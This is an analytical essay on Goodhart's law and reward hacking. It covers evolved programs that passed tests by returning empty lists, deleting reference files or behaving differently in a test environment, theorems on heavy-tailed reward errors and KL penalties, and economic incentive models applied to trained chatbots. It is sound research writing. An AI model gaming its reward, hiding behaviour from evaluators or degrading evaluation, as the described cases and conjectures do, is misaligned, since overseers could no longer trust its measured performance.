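GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores candidate programs on the tests they pass. One test for a sorting program checked whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as ordered. In another experiment, programs scored well if their output matched a set of stored files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a ship, and some applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero. In this extremal effect, the simulator scored a landing that would have destroyed the plane as perfectly gentle.

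Charles Ofria's experiment came closest to deception. He studied self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. He then made the inputs random. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, which gave each program a chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking speed along each line of descent in the normal environment. Because his test determined which programs survived, selection also favored programs that could pass it, even though the test looked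 like an audit measure.

Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The accounts prove that blind selection can produce such behaviour, but they can't show how often it does.

### What different kinds of search can reach

None of these cases requires intent, so deliberate gaming cannot be what all Goodhart effects have in common. They also weaken the idea that adversarial effects are a separate mechanism, because Ofria's programs defeated his test just as a cheat would, yet had no goals in the ordinary sense. Some theorists go further and treat selection and incentives as equivalent in practice, but processes that optimize the same proxy can differ greatly in what they can find.

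Choosing once from a fixed pool can only pick something already in it. All of Smaldino and McElreath's labs started with an effort of 75, so picking the best one at the start would have yielded a lab with an effort of 75. Repeated copying with small changes produced labs more careless than any in the starting pool.

Repeated selection helps find an exploit only if the intermediate steps raise the score. Suppose an exploit needs ten changes, each of which turns up by chance once in 100 tries. If each change raises the score a little, selection can keep it when it appears, and roughly 1,000 tries will be enough. If the score rises only when all ten are in place, they must turn up together by chance, which happens once in $10^{20}$ tries. But a person who understands the scoring can still make all ten changes on purpose.

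Best-of-n sampling is a single choice from a pool. Reinforcement learning is closer to repeated selection with variation, because each round's answers come from a model that the rewards of earlier rounds have altered. In an idealised version, the probability $p$ of an answer changes to

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{w}{\bar{w}},$$

where $w$ is a number that increases with the answer's reward and $\bar{w}$ is its average over all answers. Biologists use the same equation for a variant's share of the next generation, with $w$ as its number of offspring.

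Real training departs from this ideal. It calculates a gradient, an estimate of how a small change to each numerical weight would affect the reward, so it needs fewer trials than random mutation. All answers also depend on the same weights, so rewarding padded answers to one question can lead to padded answers to others. But training has no more foresight than evolution does. It can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never gives, or plan a series of changes that increases the reward only at the end.

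Training may produce a model that can plan, just as evolution, which has no foresight, produced people who can plan. A language model that can work out how a program will score its answer may find, in one attempt, an exploit that random variation would almost never reach, and training can then make use of that exploit common. Evolving programs are therefore the closer comparison for the training procedure, but a trained model that can reason about its reward may be more like teachers and police officers.

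## When does pushing on a proxy harm the goal?

Several researchers have proved theorems about when a higher proxy score goes with a worse result. Such a theorem covers a school, a population of laboratories or a language model equally well, provided its assumptions hold there. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with the equation

$$M = G + D,$$

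where $M$ is the proxy, $G$ the goal and $D$ the discrepancy. They model optimization pressure as selection. Discard every option that scores below a cut-off $m$, look at the survivors, and raise $m$.

### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort what can happen to the survivors into four cases.

| Outcome | As the cut-off rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative, and the expected goal climbs to its maximum |
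| Benign | The correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the expected goal still climbs to its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" differently, to mean that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This can happen while the expected goal is still well above its minimum.

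Bell curves give the benign outcome. If goal and discrepancy jointly follow bell curves centred on zero, then for a high cut-off

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \cdot m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, so the fraction is positive. The expected goal then rises without limit, while the correlation among the survivors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. In the earlier hiring example, the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.38 in the top tenth of applicants to about 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.19 in the top millionth. Average ability in those groups rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 3.5.

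The fraction is the ordinary regression slope of the goal on the proxy. So if everything follows bell curves, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, even when the goal and the discrepancy are correlated.

### Errors with heavy tails

A quantity $D$ has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows, meaning that $e^{tx} P(D > x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$. Bell curves have light tails, but power laws have heavy ones because each doubling of $x$ cuts that chance by the same factor.

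Suppose a fund chooses among projects whose true worth ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Every estimate is too high, by 10 on average, and the size of the error is independent of the project's worth. In one version the errors follow an exponential distribution, and in the other they follow a power law, with a minimum error of 6.7 and errors becoming eight times rarer with each doubling in size.

| Lowest estimate accepted | Average worth, exponential errors | Average worth, power-law errors |
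|---|---|---|
| Any | 50 | 50 |
| 105 | 90 | 95 |
| 150 | 90 | 75 |
| 200 | 90 | 67 |
| 500 | 90 | 56 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that both patterns hold generally for this kind of goal. The goal levels off when the errors are exponential. When they follow a power law, it rises and then falls back towards the average of all the projects, which is what the fund would get by picking at random.

A fund that checked its estimates beforehand would have had no warning, because the power-law errors have a smaller standard deviation (5.8 against 10) and the estimates containing them correlate better with true worth across all projects (0.98 against 0.94).

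To reach an estimate of 200, a worthless project needs an error of 200 and a project worth 100 needs an error of 100. Under the power law, the larger error is only eight times rarer. At a cut-off of 1,000, the worthless project needs an error of 1,000 and the other needs 900, so the worthless one is 73% as likely to get through. With exponential errors, the project worth 100 is about 22,000 times as likely to get through as the worthless one, however high the cut-off.

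The estimates can even rank the projects that pass the cut-off backwards. With these numbers, power-law errors of at least $x$ average $1.5x$. At a cut-off of 200, the worthless projects that pass therefore have an average estimate of 300, compared with 250 for those worth 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this outcome strong. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions it is weak, because average worth ends at 50 rather than 0.

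Heavy-tailed errors don't do this damage if the goal has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers tends to 1. An option with an extreme score is then probably extremely good.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

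$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \text{KL divergence},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model whose answers resemble the familiar ones will stay where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

If a starting model's answers earn a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, answers that earn more than 1,000 turn up once in a billion. Changing the model to give such answers once in a hundred, and otherwise behave as before, raises the average reward by about 15. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.15 nats. If the changed model instead gives answers that earn more than a million once in 100,000, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If rewards had followed a normal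 distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence that small could have raised the average by no more than 0.02.

A model can therefore achieve any reward with almost no penalty by going further into the tail. If the extreme rewards are errors and the goal has a light tail, the answers are on average no more helpful than at the start. The example also shows a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of pressure, since it can be near zero even when the gain on the proxy is enormous.

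The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, and that the value of the goal may then grow too. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty lets the expected value of the goal rise without limit. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail but could misstate the goal in a new way. For instance, capped rewards would penalize a trading program equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

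### When bad options have the biggest errors

In the fund example, average worth never falls below 50 as long as the error is independent of worth, however heavy the error's tail. A better project needs a smaller error to pass any given cut-off, so it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Independent errors can therefore remove the benefit of selection, but they can't make it worse than choosing at random.

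That kind of harm can occur only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so a routine check would not reveal a problem. But the discrepancy has a thicker tail for worse options. As the cut-off rises, the highest scores come from worse and worse options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

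Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome also links large errors to low values of the goal. As the cut-off $m$ rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the cut-off reduces the expected goal to a quarter when $b = 3$ and to an eighth when $b = 4$. A lighter tail therefore does more harm here, the opposite of what the fund example would suggest. This is because, in this construction, a larger $b$ also means that a given large error occurs at a lower value of the goal, so I would not read the result as a general rule about tails.

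Even light tails give no protection once independence fails. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal that follows a standard bell curve and an error that affects only middling options. Options within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have none. A very high score is then far more likely to be a middling option with a large error than an excellent one scored correctly. The expected goal tends to 1, although much better options exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the middling options those at the upper edge need the smallest errors, and they come to dominate.)

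Feedback can create the same dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy was a forecast of the user's satisfaction that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the parameters themselves and present the result as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommenders.

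### What the proxy leaves out

The goal and the discrepancy also move in opposite directions when raising the proxy uses up something the goal needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several valued features, each with a lowest possible value. The goal increases with every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimization settles down, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy measures, and score higher, so optimization would not yet have settled.

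Their example is a content feed with four valued features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A feed that starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6 has a total of 18. If the company then optimizes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero, the feed ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. It could pass through the best feed on the way.

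Minimizing the neglected features need not be harmful, because they may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proposed *compactness* as a condition that guarantees harm. Roughly, it requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or is worse than any chosen level. Diminishing returns can produce compactness if each feature adds less to the goal per unit of resources as it grows. Given compactness, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below any chosen level, so long as some neglected feature can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimization method that ends up maximizing the proxy.

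Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can go below zero, the goal is $x + y$, and resources allow only states with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The proxy is $x$, so the discrepancy is $-y$, which grows as beauty declines. Maximizing $x$ drives $y$ to zero and leaves $2^x = 19$, or $x \approx 4.25$. The goal ends at about 4.25 regardless of where the process began.

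From a start at (3, 3), optimizing the proxy lowers the goal from 6 to 4.25, though not necessarily at once. An optimizer that used the spare resources first could reach (3.58, 3), raising the goal to 6.58. After that, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty, and it must give up more and more beauty for the same gain. At (4, 2) the goal is back to 6, and gaining the last quarter-point of happiness means losing 2 points of beauty. From a start at (2, 2), optimizing the same proxy raises the goal from 4 to 4.25.

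Compactness is too weak a condition to distinguish the two cases, because it holds in both. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough. Here beauty can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. If it could fall to −10, the total would end near −5.7.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every goal with a floor, and proxies can surely do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks the states. The optimizer still moves from (3, 3) to a worse state, but compactness now fails.

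He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps some neglected feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. In the example, the best state has both features at about 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds from either start. *Actual Balance* holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. When it holds, maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the current value of 6 is higher than that of any feasible state without beauty, but not at (2, 2).

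Actual Balance nearly restates the conclusion, since under the theorem the optimizer already ends with every neglected feature at its minimum. But it is useful because it turns an abstract condition into a practical question. An education authority could ask whether its schools are better today than schools that taught nothing outside the exam would be. If they are, a bonus could do a lot of harm; if they were already failing at everything, even narrow drilling may help. As Neth acknowledges, the answer applies only to the long run. Neither condition gives the speed of the decline, and outside events may stop the process before it gets that far.

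### Proxies that could never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard anyone optimizes it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when one exists. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi'),$$

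where $J$ is the average total reward that a way of behaving earns.

A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it is no longer hackable. The robot may still ignore the kitchen, but no set of clean rooms scores higher than another set that is worth more. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing included.

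The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, which scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. If it instead cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time, it scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rates all behaviour equally. This remains true even if we consider only behaviour that scores nearly the maximum on the proxy. With a finite list of possible behaviours, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

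Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the negative result is the one that applies to them. But that result only concerns whether hacking is possible. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of behaviours, even if no training process would ever move from the better one to the worse. The paper notes that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Nearly every exam, sales target and reward model is hackable by this definition, including the ones that do more good than harm.

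Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a less demanding test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider only proxies that correlate with the goal under some starting behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the behaviour that maximizes it achieves less of the goal than the starting behaviour did, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition. Like Actual Balance, this test compares the result with the status quo. The proxy used by the fund with power-law errors is not hackable by this test, because the fund's projects never average less than 50, even though selecting too strictly lost most of what selection had gained.

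### Checking the conditions

These conditions have to be checked separately in each institution or trained system, and we can't tell which one holds just from seeing the goal rise and then fall. The fund's curve and Neth's both have this shape, but the fund's comes only from independent errors and Neth's only from a trade-off between features.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions for two openly available reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and 16,000 passages written by a chatbot with the larger one. Rewards for the chatbot's passages roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's rewards for random text. The larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous.

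Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. The best they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's answers, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making the chatbot give that text 1% of the time would move it about 13 nats from the original and raise the average reward by about 0.02, whereas the exploit in their theorem raises the average reward a lot with little divergence.

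These results suggest that the total reward has light tails in two small models from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues infer from this that the error is probably light-tailed too. A stronger search might have found heavier tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it in other reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent. If so, whether the answers with the largest errors are also bad matters more than the shape of the tails, and the only way to find out is to apply an audit measure to the highest-scoring answers.

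In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi were still calling for empirical studies of how common heavy-tailed proxies are in other applications. Neth defends his balance conditions as plausible but does not measure them in any real case. Measuring them would mean assessing the features the proxy omits, and people often omit a feature because they can't measure it well.

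## Do economic models of gaming apply to trained AI systems?

Economists have a standard explanation for why a teacher paid for exam results neglects whatever the exam leaves out. The explanation applies to a chatbot trained on a reward only if a system in training meets the assumptions economists make about people.

### A teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills that the tests cover.

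Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on tested skills and $t_2$ hours on reasoning, which no exam measures. Each hour on tested skills adds one mark to the class's score, and the school pays her a bonus of £$\alpha$ per mark. Her effort costs her, in pounds,

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 6(t_1 + t_2).$$

The last term is the satisfaction she gets from teaching, so she will do some work without a bonus. The middle term makes the tasks compete, because an hour on one is more tiring the more time she gives to the other. She maximizes $\alpha t_1 - C$, which gives

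$$t_1 = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha, \qquad t_2 = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha.$$

The last two columns below show the value of her teaching minus the cost of the extra effort that the bonus induces. They leave out the bonus payment because the school can offset it in her fixed salary. An hour on tested skills is worth £3 in both columns.

| Bonus per mark | Tested hours | Untested hours | Net value if an untested hour is worth £3 | Net value if it is worth £6 |
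|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | £24 | £36 |
| £1.50 | 6 | 3 | £25.50 | £34.50 |
| £3 | 8 | 2 | £24 | £30 |
| £6 | 12 | 0 | £12 | £12 |

Each extra hour the teacher spends on tested skills takes half an hour away from reasoning. If both are worth £3 an hour, the extra hour adds a net £1.50, and the best bonus is also £1.50. If reasoning is worth £6 an hour, the gain and the loss cancel, and the best bonus is zero. If it is worth £9, any bonus lowers the value of her teaching, even before allowing for her effort.

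Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and the $C$ terms are second derivatives of the cost. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the unmeasured time that each extra measured hour displaces, which is one half in the example. The denominator reflects the teacher's dislike of risk, $r$, and the noise in the score, $\sigma^2$. Noise shrinks the bonus but can't bring it to zero, whereas competition between tasks can. The numerator may be negative, in which case the best bonus is a penalty on good scores. But if a teacher can lower her pupils' scores at no cost to herself, she has a reason to do so under a penalty, and the school's best bonus is then zero.

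A fixed wage is also best when only total hours tire the worker, however she divides them between tasks, and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus would then draw all her time to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care can't. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, but the proof assumes the builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage and to divide the time as the customer asks.

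If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and everything reverses. A bonus for basic skills then produces more teaching of reasoning too.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

An employer might look for a measure that has tracked the goal closely in the past. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that what a contract can achieve depends on the relationship between the measure and the employer's objective, and that the result generally falls short of the ideal even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version in which the goal $y$ and the proxy $p$ both respond to two kinds of action:

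$$y = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad p = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2 + \phi.$$

The numbers $f$ and $g$ describe how strongly each action moves the goal and the proxy, and $\varepsilon$ and $\phi$ are outside influences. If the actions cost $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$, a worker paid $b$ per unit of the proxy chooses $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$. The best bonus is

$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta,$$

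where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of responses. The best bonus achieves a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the surplus that a perfect measure would allow.

Say a unit of teaching adds 5 to competence and 3 to the exam score, while a unit of drilling adds nothing to competence and 4 to the score. Then $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, and a bonus on the exam captures at most 36% of the possible benefit. Scores and competence could still correlate at 0.95 before anyone paid a bonus, if both mostly reflected parents' income. A classroom inspection that responds only to teaching, but also varies greatly with the inspector's mood, might hardly correlate with competence. A teacher who doesn't mind risk would still respond to it perfectly, but the noise matters for a teacher who does. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes a measure by both its distortion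 and its noise.

The angle also applies to machine learning, without any assumption that programs have motives. A small step of reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Its effect on the goal is proportional to $|f||g|\cos\theta$, where $f$ and $g$ are now the gradients of the goal and the reward. Even if a reward model agreed with people on thousands of ordinary answers, following its gradient may still lead to padded answers. The angle is hard to measure because developers can calculate the gradient of the reward but not that of a goal they can't observe.

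### People who game a program

*Strategic classification* is a branch of machine learning that applies the same kind of reasoning to people who face an automated decision. In the usual set-up, which *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes, a lender publishes a rule $h$ for approving loans. An applicant whose true data are $x$ then submits whatever $x'$ maximizes

$$h(x') - c(x, x'),$$

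where $c$ is the cost of changing the data.

Suppose applicants who truly score 50 or more will repay. Approval is worth £200 to each applicant, and raising a score by a point without becoming more creditworthy costs £20. With a cut-off of 50, everyone who truly scores 40 or more gets a loan. A lender who expects this can raise the cut-off to 60, which is worth reaching only for applicants who truly score at least 50. The decisions are accurate again, but a sound applicant who scores 52 must spend £160 to look like a 60. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the total of such spending by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

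The statistician in Hennessy and Goodhart's model makes the same correction by subtracting the expected manipulation from every prediction. The model is structural, meaning that it addresses the Lucas critique by including people's responses. But past data were collected when nobody had a reason to manipulate them, so they don't show what manipulation costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) therefore studies a learner who doesn't know applicants' true data or their manipulation costs, and who has to improve the rule using manipulated applications that arrive one at a time.

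Applying these models to reward hacking requires reversing the roles, so that the reward model is the published rule and the chatbot is the applicant.

### Putting a chatbot in the applicant's place

Economic models of gaming assume that the applicant knows the rule before acting. This is an idealisation even for people, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes a more realistic account of how they respond. A chatbot in training usually has no description of its reward model. After enough training, its answers may look as though it had known the rule all along, so the economic model can describe the result of training but not the process. But the economic model will also predict exploits that training never finds because it lacks foresight, unless the chatbot can work out how its answers will be scored.

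The idea of private information also applies to trained AI systems, but what is hidden is often the quality of the work rather than how effort is divided. An employer can't see how a teacher divides her effort and has to infer it from results. A developer can read every answer a system gives, repeat the same question a thousand times and inspect the weights, but often can't tell whether a long technical answer is correct. Institutions have this problem too, for example when a patient judges a surgeon.

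The cost of effort is harder to translate, since a chatbot doesn't tire. The closest counterpart is the training penalty for moving away from the starting model. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, much like the cost in Gibbons's model, and weakening the penalty has a similar effect to raising the bonus. The multitask result, however, also requires the measured and unmeasured qualities to compete. They compete if answers are limited to 200 words and flattery takes up space needed for a caveat. But if practice on mathematics problems also improves a model's reasoning about law, rewarding mathematics improves both. Studies of teachers can't settle whether the qualities compete in a language model, which is what the sign of $C_{12}$ represents.

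### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions resemble contracts closely enough for the comparison to be useful. A *complete contract* would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons: designers overlook side effects, engineering is expensive, and some rewards can't be built with known methods. The comparison is weaker for gaps that arise from bargaining, since a machine and its designer don't negotiate over the reward.

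They apply the multitask result to a self-driving car. It is fairly easy to reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore need to reward quick arrival less strongly than they could, as a school might need to do with exam results.

Their main argument, however, is that people follow rules outside their contracts that a machine may lack. A worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel guilty. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing comparable and knocks the vase over. If so, records of gaming in institutions could understate how far a system without such rules would go, because the people in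 those records were restrained by them. Language models complicate the example because they have learned from text full of these rules, though knowing a rule doesn't guarantee following it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract analogy to language models and describes its specific implications for them as underexplored.

### A proof and two conjectures

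Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the correspondence formal. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The designer gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, the evaluation rewards it at a rate $r_i$, and the agent acts as though its own weights were

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if the evaluation covers } i, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

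The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation determines behaviour in place of the designer's goal. Qualities the evaluation doesn't cover lose the largest share of their weight. Wang and Huang prove that, when every quality gets some effort, the uncovered ones get less than they should and the total result is worse than the best possible.

The proof is sound, but in addition to the "five minimal axioms" in the abstract, it assumes that the agent behaves as though it maximized this weighted sum with $\lambda$ above zero. That amounts to assuming that the agent overvalues whatever the evaluation covers, which is most of the conclusion.

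They add an index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. Developers could estimate it before release because they can differentiate a reward model, which no employer can do with a bonus scheme. If human raters struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" answers from pleasing but false ones, the index predicts flattery. However, the stated rule that an index above 1 means excessive effort is wrong, because effort is limited and another quality may be over-rewarded even more.

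Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents that use software tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If one pair in five interacts, 100 tools produce 1,090 qualities to check, and 1,000 tools produce 100,900. An evaluator who can make three checks per tool covers 28% of the qualities with 100 tools and 3% with 1,000. The assumptions imply this fall in coverage, but they do not imply Wang and Huang's further conclusion that reward hacking grows without limit.

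Suppose 100 qualities matter equally, $\lambda$ is one half, each covered quality is rewarded at its true value, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If the evaluation covers 50 qualities, each uncovered quality gets 40% of its ideal effort, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If it covers one, each uncovered quality gets 97% of its ideal effort and the shortfall is about 0.5%, because a single covered quality draws away little effort. If it covers none, the distortion disappears, as it does when a teacher is paid a fixed wage. Narrower coverage could still make the distortion worse if the evaluation weighted the few covered qualities much more heavily, but that would be a further assumption.

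Treating a reward model that returns one overall score as covering only one quality is also a problem. A single score can reflect many qualities, just as an exam total includes marks for every topic tested.

The paper's account of agents that degrade the evaluation is explicitly conjecture. Wang and Huang suppose that a more capable agent produces more complex work, which is harder to assess, and that an agent might also spend effort on making its work harder to assess. They conjecture that an agent starts making this effort once its capability passes some threshold, and that just above the threshold, greater capability may leave the designer worse off. Their argument for the threshold is partial because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation crosses zero only once. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and measuring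 the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

### Paying an agent and changing one

All these models assume that a bonus changes the teacher's incentives but leaves her preferences fixed. Training changes the dispositions of the AI system itself, and this is the most serious objection to treating the two cases alike.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a related difficulty. People bring their own interests to a job and need a reason to serve their employer's, but a designer chooses an AI system's goal, so there seems to be no conflict to resolve. They reply that the designer supplies only a stated reward, and that once this differs from what people value, the system and designer are in effect playing a game against each other. They assume that the trained system pursues its reward. But a chatbot ordinarily receives no reward after training. Its weights contain whatever habits the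 reward reinforced, which may or may not include pursuing reward.

The two views differ on what happens when the pressure stops. In the economic model, if the school withdraws the £3 bonus, the teacher goes from eight hours on tested skills and two on reasoning back to four hours on each. If a company switches off the reward model, the chatbot keeps padding its answers until someone trains it again. Institutions can change dispositions too, but largely by changing who works there. Gibbons cites a windscreen-fitting firm whose output rose after it introduced piece rates, partly because the new pay attracted a different workforce.

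Wang and Huang describe training on human feedback as reshaping an agent's preferences, and they represent this change as a lower $\lambda$. They propose to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. A chatbot that pads every answer, whether or not anyone is scoring it, would have an estimated $\lambda$ of zero, which in their model means that it fully shares the designer's goal.

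The economic models apply better to comparisons between separate training runs. Two copies of the same starting model, one trained under a strong penalty and the other under a weak one, resemble two teachers offered different bonuses. The multitask result predicts which copy will neglect unmeasured qualities more, if those qualities compete with the measured ones. A single system would resemble the teacher more closely if it could tell when it was being scored and padded its answers only then.

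## How much gaming has been measured in schools, hospitals and firms?

Theory can't settle whether a bonus makes teachers neglect what the exam leaves out, because that depends on how teachers respond. A field study can help if it compares the rewarded measure with an audit measure that carries no reward.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, distinguish gaming from *effort substitution*, which is working less on whatever nobody measures. A school that cuts music lessons to make room for mathematics has substituted effort, but its mathematics scores may accurately reflect what pupils have learned. A second mathematics test would not detect the harm, so somebody would have to assess the pupils' music as well.

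### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The most careful measurement of outright cheating comes from Chicago's public schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt examined every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, looking for two traces that a teacher might leave by changing answers.

One trace is a jump in scores that doesn't last, because pupils can't carry forward knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt scored each class by

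$$r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the rank of the class's improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and $r_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same pupils' improvement the year after. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores about 1.7. A class that ranks 0.95 both times, as it might after a year with a gifted teacher, scores about 0.9.

The other trace is an odd pattern of answers. Many pupils may give the same run of answers in the middle of the test, or a class may miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

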